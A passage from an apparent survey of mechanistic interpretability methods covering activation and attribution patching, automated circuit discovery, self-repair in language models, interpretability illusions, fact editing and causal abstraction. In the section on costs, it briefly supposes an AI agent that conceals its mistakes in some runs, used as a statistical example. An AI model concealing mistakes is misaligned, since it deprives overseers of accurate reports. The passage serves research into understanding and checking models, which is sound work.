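Kramár and colleagues address the first problem by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. They address the second by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time, so that the two effects don't always cancel. They then use the estimates only to choose which components to actually patch, starting with those that look most important, which identifies any false alarms among them. They also patch random groups of the remaining components,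 which gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the estimates missed.

Other researchers have tried to improve the estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains a method that averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a calculation that divides the output's score among the components layer by layer. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature and describes another method that learns the typical errors from a few real patches. These methods keep most of the speed, but a researcher who needs to know the effect of one component can simply patch it.

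### Searching for circuits automatically

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that uses patching to automate part of the search for circuits. It treats the network as a graph, in which the components are nodes and an edge connects each component to every later one that reads its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the information passing along that edge with the corrupted version. If the output hardly changes, the algorithm deletes the edge. The edges that remain are the proposed circuit.

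ACDC usually measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all next tokens before and after the replacement. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The algorithm recovered most of several circuits that people had already found by hand. Users still had to choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure beforehand, and work out afterwards what the remaining components do.

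GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026). At one run per edge for each of 100 prompt pairs, ACDC needs about a million runs, or six minutes under the assumptions in the table. Syed and colleagues avoided most of these runs with a method they call edge attribution patching, which uses attribution patching to score all the edges together and keeps those with the highest scores. It recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, one of which was the indirect-object task.

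It is odd that a rough estimate beat the real measurement, particularly when the two agreed so poorly on the Python task. But finding a circuit is easier than measuring each effect accurately, because the algorithm only has to separate the edges that matter from those that don't. Syed and colleagues also point out that the hand-found circuits used as the correct answers are themselves imperfect. On the Python task, they got better results by running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on what was left.

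The choice of measure affects these methods differently. Edge attribution patching can't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in this setting because the divergence is at its minimum, 0, when nothing has changed. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero.

### Where the tests stop being cheap

Testing heads one at a time can miss those that only work together. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the right answer only if A and B both supply the right information. Restoring just one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Noising would find both, but it would miss A and B if either were enough by itself. A researcher can test both directions, then pairs, then sets of three, but 144 heads can be combined into 2^144 sets, or about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to test exhaustively however much computing power increases. ACDC avoids an exhaustive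 search by deleting edges one at a time, so it examines only a tiny share of the possible circuits and may overlook a better one.

Large models pose a separate problem because they have so many places to patch. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token position in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. One run on such a prompt takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, so patching each combination in turn would take about 4 × 10^23 operations for a single pair of prompts, roughly two-thirds of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Patching a single neuron still takes only a second or so on good hardware. Interventions on large models therefore take little compute when a researcher already has a specific hypothesis, but a great deal when the researcher has to search the whole model for one.

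Many behaviours that matter for safety extend beyond one sentence of text. *Beyond Patching* notes that matching clean and corrupted prompts are feasible for templated tasks but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour. If a patch changes an AI agent's first action, everything the agent reads afterwards may change too, and the two runs no longer line up. Long runs also take time to repeat. Suppose an agent conceals a mistake in 10 per cent of its runs, and patching one head reduces this to 5 per cent. A researcher would need more than 400 runs with the patch, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. If each run lasts an hour, testing that one head takes over 800 hours of running time.

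It is harder for a program to measure whether steering has made a reply more honest than to compare the logits of "Mary" and "John". An experiment with 50 directions, five strengths and 40 questions produces 10,000 replies, which would take a person 167 hours to read at one minute each. An AI judge would be much faster, but its errors would affect the score.

AI agents that run interpretability experiments also have to read the results and decide what to do next. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 patching as one of several ready-made tools in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). The agent wrote prompts and named the component to test, and a separate program ran the experiment. The agent analysed each component three times, calling its tools about 14 times per analysis and 6,382 times across the study. Claude is far larger than GPT-2 small, so thinking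 about a patch in GPT-2 takes much more computation than running it.

All of these methods require access to the model's weights and activations. Companies offer many of the most capable models only as a service that returns text, so outside researchers can't patch them unless the company agrees. Most published circuits come from small open models. Haklay and colleagues collected six circuit analyses to compare with their agent's work. Five were of models with fewer than 400 million weights, and the sixth was of a model with 7 billion.

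### Experiments on brains

Even with these limits, interpretability researchers have far better experimental access than neuroscientists. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying artificial networks:

- A researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli.
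- The strength of every connection is available. Even a complete map of the connections in a brain wouldn't show how strong each one is, or whether it excites or inhibits.
- Recordings contain no noise, and the neurons don't tire or change between one recording and the next.
- Researchers in different places can study exactly the same network. Olah's example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars, which he and his collaborators all know by its number. No two animals have the same neurons.
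- Researchers can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or rewrite individual connections.

Neuroscientists can do something similar to the last of these with optogenetics, which switches neurons on or off with light. They first have to make the chosen neurons sensitive to light, usually by introducing a gene, and then wait, often for weeks, for the neurons to produce the protein it encodes. They may also have to implant an optical fibre and train the animal to do a task. If the experiment suggests a different set of neurons, they may need another animal, whereas a researcher working on an artificial network changes one line of code.

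Olah says in the essay that he knows little about neuroscience, but the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay sees a similar difference in access. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she writes that researchers have far more control over artificial networks than is possible even in *C. elegans*, one of the simplest animals neuroscientists study. She therefore proposes using artificial networks to test whether neuroscientists' methods of analysis lead to real understanding. She doubts that recording technology was ever the only obstacle, since researchers who can observe and change everything in a network still struggle to explain it. Her concern comes partly from an earlier attempt to understand a simulated microprocessor with the standard methods of neuroscience.

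Researchers with access to a network still have to come up with hypotheses about it. Olah says it is hard to tell whether a neuron detects a dog's head, only an ear or an eye, or something unrelated that often appears in pictures of dogs. He sees a deeper problem in that researchers don't know the range of functions a neuron might have, so they can't just list the candidates and design an experiment to distinguish them.

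### Speed, scale and noise

Interventions on a single next word easily meet the speed condition in Jason Wei's account of what makes a task easy to verify. They also meet the scale condition, because a researcher can process many prompts at once and run copies of the model on as many machines as the budget allows. Each copy behaves like the original apart from tiny rounding differences. Long agent runs and written replies do worse on both conditions, for the reasons above.

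Patching is harder to rate on noise. Repeating a patch on the same prompts gives practically the same number, so the measurement has almost no noise. But Wei's condition is that the score should track the quality of the solution, and a patching score also depends on choices researchers make before they run anything. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested two ways of corrupting the indirect-object sentences. One replaced the second mention of the subject with the other name, as in the example with John and Mary. The other added random noise to the model's representation of that second mention. They patched every head in GPT-2 small, averaged the effects over 500 prompts and picked out the heads with unusually large effects.

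When Zhang and Nanda measured the effects by probability, replacing the name identified one of the three name movers and neither of the two main heads that detect repeated names. Adding random noise identified none of the name movers and one of the two repetition detectors. It also made another repetition-detecting head appear to hurt the model's performance on the task, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that the head helps. Rerunning either version would give the same answer. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal processing, and they recommend replacing the name.

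## What does a successful intervention show, and what does it leave open?

Researchers can have full access to a system and run perfectly repeatable experiments on it, yet still fail to understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know how this chip works at every level, so they could check the findings of standard neuroscience methods against the known answer.

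### A chip with each part removed

Jonas and Kording simulated a chip accurately enough to run video games. It had 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, and they could record or remove any of them. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. For 1,565 transistors, the removal made no difference, and for 1,560, it kept all three games from starting. Removing any one of the other 385 kept only some of the games from starting.

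Suppose removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not two other games. The result is true and repeatable, but it doesn't show that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistor is part of something much simpler, such as a circuit that adds two binary digits. Donkey Kong depends on that circuit while starting up and the other two games don't, but a fourth game might.

Other methods also found real patterns that explained little. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording present as examples had no direct connection with brightness. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, where the chip holds numbers it is working on, affect a part called the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. None of the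 methods came close to showing what electrical engineering students learn, that the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by doing arithmetic or moving numbers.

The study was deliberately naive. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of three games, and they think they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers do isolate behaviours in this way, and the indirect-object sentences were designed for that purpose. Lindsay, who doubts the methods of neuroscience partly because of this study, warns that complex systems are "easy to find stories in". She recommends deriving a prediction from the story and running an experiment that could refute it. Jonas and Kording agree that testing a hypothesis about the right structure would be reasonably easy, but they had no method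 for arriving at one.

### What one result establishes

The result of a patching experiment is a difference between two runs:

effect = m(x, with c taken from x′) − m(x).

Here x is the prompt, c is the component, x′ is the prompt that supplies the replacement activation, and m is the measure, such as the logit difference. The result depends on all four choices, so changing any one of them may give a different but equally correct number.

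In the example with John and Mary, restoring one head's clean activation restored 60 per cent of the logit difference. This shows that the head's activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects which name the model chooses. The experiment leaves open whether the head matters in other sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no conclusions about behaviour outside the prompts the researcher tested.

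A successful intervention also doesn't show that the other components are unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the experimenter corrupts both words and then restores only the neuron's activation, the model predicts "Prize" again, so that activation is sufficient. But the restored activation comes from an uncorrupted run, in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Another run with the head's activation corrupted would show that the head is necessary.

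### Redundant parts

Suppose a component C gives the right answer (1) or fails to (0), depending on two earlier components, A and B. Both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND arrangement, C gives the right answer only if A and B are both 1, while in an OR arrangement it does so if at least one of them is 1.

| Run | A | B | Output of AND | Output of OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
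| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A and B removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B behaves the same way as A, so a researcher who only removes components will miss both parts of the OR arrangement, and one who only restores them will miss both parts of the AND arrangement.

Testing each component in both directions exposes these errors and takes only one extra run per component. A program can do this by default, even when no one suspects a problem. But both tests can miss components in slightly larger arrangements. Suppose C gives the right answer if A and B are both working or if D and E are both working. Removing A has no effect because D and E are enough, and restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, D and E, so all four look irrelevant in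 both tests. Removing A and D together would stop the behaviour, and testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes only minutes. But if there were a third route to the answer, removing any one pair would not stop the behaviour.

### Self-repair

Language models contain something like the OR arrangement, except that the spare part may do very little until the main one fails. Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small in 2022, when they ablated the three name movers and other heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the three heads changed the average logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, or 11 per cent, even though these heads help write the right name into the output. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss.

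In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's activation is replaced with its activation from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information.

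Later layers compensated in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed more than usual. The late MLP layers, which process each token separately and often push down the leading answer, pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that adds 2 to the logit seems to add only 0.6 when a researcher ablates it.

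McGrath and colleagues originally wanted to automate ablation studies. They warn that an automated ranking of components by total effect will not fully reflect how the intact network works. The ranking will still provide some useful information, because other components usually compensate only partly for the one that was ablated.

Nor can the program correct for self-repair with a fixed factor. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the research to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for some models. They define self-repair as

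self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's own contribution, so the model did better without the head.

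A second round of ablation can find the backups. Gong and colleagues remove the three name movers, ablate every other head in turn, and rank the heads by how much more each one matters than it did in the intact model. If you pick a known backup and another head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on the intact model can be identical for a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so a more careful analysis of the intact model may not help.

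On 100 prompts, Gong and colleagues' method needs about 28,000 runs of GPT-2 small, which take about ten seconds at the speed assumed earlier for a full sweep. But this second experiment is that quick only for someone who already knows most of the circuit, because the researcher has to specify which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40 per cent, no better than guessing. Repeating the procedure for all 487,344 possible sets of three heads in GPT-2 small would take about two months.

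### Backups or counterweights?

Researchers agree that ablating a component often does less damage than its direct effect suggests, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that other components switch on to repair the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that some components, which they call counterweights, already oppose the main one in the intact model, and that the ablation lifts this opposition. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two explanations, because it compares the intact model with only one altered state.

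Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the size of the intervention. They used pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its verdict. They could set these neurons to their normal value (λ = 1), to the midpoint between their values for the true and the false statement (λ = 0), to the opposite value (λ = −1) or to points in between. They found that the contribution of a later component to the verdict is roughly

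E = k + γλ,

where k and γ are fixed for that component and type of statement. Suppose k is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint and 2 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compares only the intact model with the midpoint sees a component go from hindering the answer to helping it, and may call this repair. The component has followed the same straight line throughout.

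In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 68 of the 81 components that Ahmad and colleagues tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted two further settings fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against a switch for the tested components. But the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the network.

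Components also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so findings about GPT-2's backup components may not apply to newer models.

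Other evidence suggests that opposition isn't the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M in which researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, one after another. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copying almost stopped contributing. When the researchers cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still responded but the backup heads did not. The two responses therefore seem to have different causes.

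Researchers have known about the ablation results since 2022 and accept them, but disagree about whether they show repair. The debate advanced when someone thought of varying the size of the intervention, which takes about as much compute per run as an ordinary ablation.

### The measure

A patch can improve the logit difference by damaging the wrong answer. Suppose that in the corrupted run "John" has a logit of 5 and "Mary" has 1, so the logit difference is −4. In the clean run it is 4. Now suppose a patch wrecks the model so badly that every word has a logit of 0. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is

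(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.5.

The patch seems to have restored half of the behaviour, but both names are now no more likely than any other word. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the error without another run. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to calculate several measures every time, because this takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

Accuracy can be misleading because it depends on a threshold. Suppose the right answer's logit comes entirely from five heads that each add 1, and the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 4.5. Removing any one head lowers the right answer's logit to 4, so the model gets the question wrong and each head looks decisive. If the wrong answer's logit is 3.5 instead, the model still answers correctly after any one head is removed, so none of them seems to matter, even though each contributes the same amount as before.

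A circuit's faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces what the full network does, is hard to measure when some heads reduce the logit difference in favour of the right answer. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2.5, for a total of 3.5. A circuit with helpful heads worth 3.5 and no opposing heads would match that total and score 100 per cent, although it lacks over 40 per cent of the helpful contribution and all of the opposition. Heimersheim and Nanda described this as an unsolved problem in 2024. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises differences in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

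### The replacement

Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers disable the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the scores of known circuits are very sensitive to apparently minor choices, such as whether researchers ablate whole components or the connections between them, and whether they replace activations with averages or with activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues concluded that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

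Self-repair happens partly because a language model rescales its activations. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the sum of its components' outputs by the size of that sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the remaining outputs count for more. Rushing and Nanda think this may account for around 30 per cent of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent to it in the cases they checked, but they studied a different task and different models.

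The type of ablation affects how often the rescaling occurs. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most to the right answer. Replacing its activation with one from unrelated text made the remaining activations count for more on 91 per cent of these tokens. This happened on 99 per cent of the tokens when they used the head's average activation, and on 100 per cent when they used zero. For another head, setting the activation to zero sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been helping. A researcher who used only zero ablation might conclude that the head was harmful.

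Researchers who corrupt the prompt with random noise have to decide how much to add. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than a well-known 2022 study of factual recall used, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

A program can check for all this even when no one suspects a particular fault. Repeating a sweep of GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement takes about 15 seconds, and calculating three measures each time adds almost no time. If the results disagree, they depend on the method, but the researcher still doesn't know which method to believe. Agreement is more reassuring, though the methods may share a fault. For example, all three of Rushing and Nanda's ablations tended to increase the effect of the remaining activations.

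### Dormant pathways

One activation often carries several kinds of information, so researchers may patch a single direction and leave the rest alone. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how the output can change as expected even when that direction doesn't represent the information in question.

A small example is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, (a, b, c), and later layers calculate the output as

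y = 2b + c.

The input s is either 1 or −1, and the network sets a = s, b = 0 and c = s. The output therefore always equals s, and only c contributes to it. The number a also follows the input, but no later computation uses it. The number b could affect the output, but it is always 0.

The experimenter now patches the direction that combines a and b equally and ignores c. The original input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the replacement comes from an input of −1, with activation (−1, 0, −1). The average of a and b is 0.5 in the original run and −0.5 in the replacement run. Patching therefore lowers both a and b by 1, and the activation becomes (0, −1, 1). The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as the network's output for an input of −1.

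This test makes the direction look like the place where the network stores s, even though the direction doesn't include c. The patch turned a difference in a, which has no effect, into a change in b, which never changes in ordinary use. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect on the indirect-object task and in factual recall. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction with the largest effect, because that search doesn't favor pathways the network really uses.

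A second patch can reveal the illusion. The experimenter drops the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patches only the rest. In the example, this leaves b, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1, while patching c changes it to −1. The test takes one more run, but nobody would have included it before someone suspected that a successful patch could work this way. Now that the problem is known, a program could run the test on every direction it finds.

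In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would find intuitive and desirable, so a test based on it could reject good explanations. They also argued that the illusions found in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. More experiments could settle the second claim but not the first, which is about what should count as an explanation. Both teams accept that patching such a direction changes the model's output.

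### Activations that never occur

In the example above, the patched activation was (0, −1, 1), which the network never produces. Zero and mean ablation often introduce such activations too. Suppose a head outputs 2 for a new name and −2 for a repeated one, and both are equally common. Its average output is 0, so both methods replace its output with a value it never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that some researchers prefer to patch in activations from other prompts for this reason. Each replacement is then an activation the network does produce, but it may still never occur together with the network's other activations.

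In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They distinguish harmless cases, in which the shift doesn't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, in which it activates a hidden pathway. They also adapted a training method to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes pernicious cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

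The effect of a strong intervention may not follow the pattern of a weak one. The linear relationships that Ahmad and colleagues found hold only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the range in which natural activations lie. Beyond that range the response levels off, so a slope estimated from very strong interventions would be too shallow. This matters for steering, which often needs a direction at many times its usual strength. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering needs this extra strength because the next layer removes part of what the experimenter adds.

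A program can flag altered activations that are far from every natural activation in a stored set, but distance is a poor guide to harm. In the three-number example, the misleading patch produced (0, −1, 1), which is about 1.4 away from the nearest natural activation, (1, 0, 1). Changing a to 5 would produce (5, 0, 1), which is 4 away, but the output would remain 1 because no later step uses a.

Another routine control is to make a random change of the same size as the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model, using random changes at the same position as the ablation but unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. If these changes had the same effect as the ablation, the ablation would show only that the network is sensitive to disturbance. In this model, how later blocks compensated depended on what the ablated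 block had computed, not just on the size of the change.

None of this matters much if the researcher only wants to change the output. Goodfire's agent could make faces smile whether or not the image generator ever produces those activations by itself. But it does matter if the researcher also claims that the model normally represents smiling that way.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have also used interventions to decide where to change a model permanently. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied how language models complete factual statements, such as where the Colosseum is. They corrupted the subject's name with random noise, then restored activations one place at a time. Restoring activations in certain MLP layers near the middle of the network had a large effect, so they edited the weights there to replace one fact with another. The edits often worked, which seemed to confirm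 that the facts were stored in those layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each fact, they compared how strongly a layer responded to the restoration test with how well editing that layer replaced the fact. The test results were not useful for choosing which layer to edit. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of what the test found for a particular fact. In one variant of the editing task, the test results did predict success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

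The restoration test finds places where the original information is enough to bring back the answer, whereas an edit can introduce new information that only has to outweigh the original. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Rome". An edit to layer 6 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 5 can change the answer without changing any weights in layer 15. Makelov and colleagues explain more specifically that an edit can work through a dormant pathway, like b in the earlier example. In either case, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

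This error is relatively easy to expose, because anyone editing a model can try several layers and compare the results. But an edit's score also depends on which questions the researcher asks. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to components chosen by different methods. Edits to the components that look up facts, chosen by analyzing the mechanism, were more durable than edits to components chosen mainly by their effect on the output. They held up better when the question came in another format, and the original fact was harder to restore by further training. A test that used only the original format could not have revealed that difference.

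## Can different explanations pass the same causal test?

Two explanations can fit all the results even if a researcher uses a sound measure, keeps the activations natural and finds every backup component. Statisticians face a similar problem, and they call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. For example, if you can observe only the sum of x and y, you can't determine x, however many observations you make. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard.

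One standard comes from causal abstraction, a theory in which an algorithm correctly describes a network if the same change has the same effect in both. This is stricter than checking that their answers match, since very different algorithms can produce the same answers.

### Making the same change twice

Consider a small network with two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal, a function known as XOR. To test an explanation of how the network does this, a researcher takes five steps:

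1. Write a candidate algorithm with intermediate variables. One option is P = A OR B, Q = NOT (A AND B), output = P AND Q.
2. Map each variable to a part of the network, such as P to one neuron and Q to another.
3. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give P the value it has for the source.
4. Run the network on the base, but give P's neuron the activation it has for the source.
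5. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs of inputs and with Q.

Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0). On the base, P is 0 and Q is 1, so the algorithm outputs 0. With P taken from the source, both variables are 1 and the output becomes 1. If the network also outputs 1 after the swap, the two agree. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which they agree:

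IIA = swaps with matching outputs / swaps tested.

Step 4 is ordinary activation patching. Causal abstraction adds a prediction for every patch, including those that should change nothing. Because those patches count toward the score, a middling score can look better than it is. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source, and swapping P changes the algorithm's output for only 5 of them. A neuron that affected nothing would agree with the algorithm on the other 11 and score 69 per cent.

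### Two readings of one circuit

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could search them almost exhaustively. One of them computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It contained 59 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone, and the researchers found 114,230 ways to interpret the neurons in those circuits.

One of the smaller circuits is simple enough to work through by hand. Its second hidden layer has two neurons, R and S, which feed the output. R's activation is lowest when the inputs differ, higher when both are 0 and highest when both are 1. An explanation made of logic gates allows R only two values, so it needs a cutoff that splits these three levels into two groups. A cutoff at 0.151 makes R mean "the inputs are equal", and a cutoff at 0.397 makes it mean "both inputs are 1". S also has three levels, and a cutoff at 0.777 makes it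 mean "the inputs are not both 1", while a cutoff at 0.987 makes it mean "the inputs differ".

| Inputs | R, cut at 0.151 | S, cut at 0.777 | R, cut at 0.397 | S, cut at 0.987 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the lower cuts, the output is always the opposite of R, regardless of S. With the higher cuts, it always equals S, regardless of R. Both explanations fit every row, but the output depends on a different neuron in each.

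A swap could separate them. Run the circuit on two different inputs, but give R the activation it has when both inputs are 0. If the output depends on R alone, it should change from 1 to 0. If it depends on S alone, it should stay at 1. Méloux and colleagues checked these readings only against activations from ordinary runs, so both passed. (The swap might also show that the output depends on both neurons, and that neither explanation is right.)

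The large totals somewhat exaggerate the problem. This circuit has 24 readings by their count, but many differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs in an ordinary run. Counting those as the same reading leaves six.

### What the swaps leave

Méloux and colleagues also tested the same network by starting with a list of 56 formulas for XOR and using swaps to look for each one among the neurons. Four formulas reached an IIA of 100 per cent. These four form two pairs that differ only in notation, so the test effectively left two formulas. One member of a pair has "not X and not Y" where the other has "not (X or Y)", with 0 and 1 exchanged in some variables.

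Such differences are harmless. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves, for the class of causal models it studies, that relabelling a hidden variable's values changes neither what an observer sees nor what an intervention does. Ignoring these differences still leaves two distinct algorithms for the XOR network. One combines A OR B with NOT (A AND B), as in the example above. The other computes A XOR B in the second hidden layer and then combines the result with A OR B again. The location of the formulas is also ambiguous, since the four formulas passed in 12 different arrangements of neurons.

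The researchers tested only two algorithms in another XOR network of the same size. Both passed, in a combined 159 arrangements. Ambiguity grew with network size, with the median number of passing arrangements rising from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one passing arrangement.

It is hard to know how far this applies to language models. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four, presumably because fewer neurons were available for each. A language model does far more than four things. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would. That is fair, but their evidence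 doesn't show how serious the problem is in those models.

### A map that contains the answers

The XOR tests swapped whole neurons. Larger networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back. They call this reversible translation an alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be as complicated as you like. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the swap test perfectly on any network, under five assumptions:

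1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof is based on a map that gives every input a serial number and writes it into each new coordinate. The activation for input 17 becomes (17, 17), and the one for input 42 becomes (42, 42). If the first coordinate stands for a variable in the algorithm, swapping that variable from input 42 into a run on input 17 gives (42, 17), which no ordinary run produces. The map can therefore translate this combination back into any unused activation, and it uses one that makes the network produce the algorithm's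 output. Every swap agrees with the algorithm, but only because the map contains the algorithm's answers. Assumption 2 guarantees that the map can distinguish the inputs, and assumption 3 guarantees that a suitable activation exists.

The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and tested them on examples held back from training. In one task, a network saw two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps that could only rotate or reflect the activations, the scores for two plausible algorithms fell sharply in the network's third layer. A researcher might conclude from this that the third layer no longer holds the algorithms' variables. But with a more flexible map, the scores were nearly perfect in all three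 layers. The flexible maps also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues did not succeed with a third algorithm, which copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. It stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps matched over 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it could not get above 55 per cent even on the training data. They suspect that the map was too small to store so many answers.

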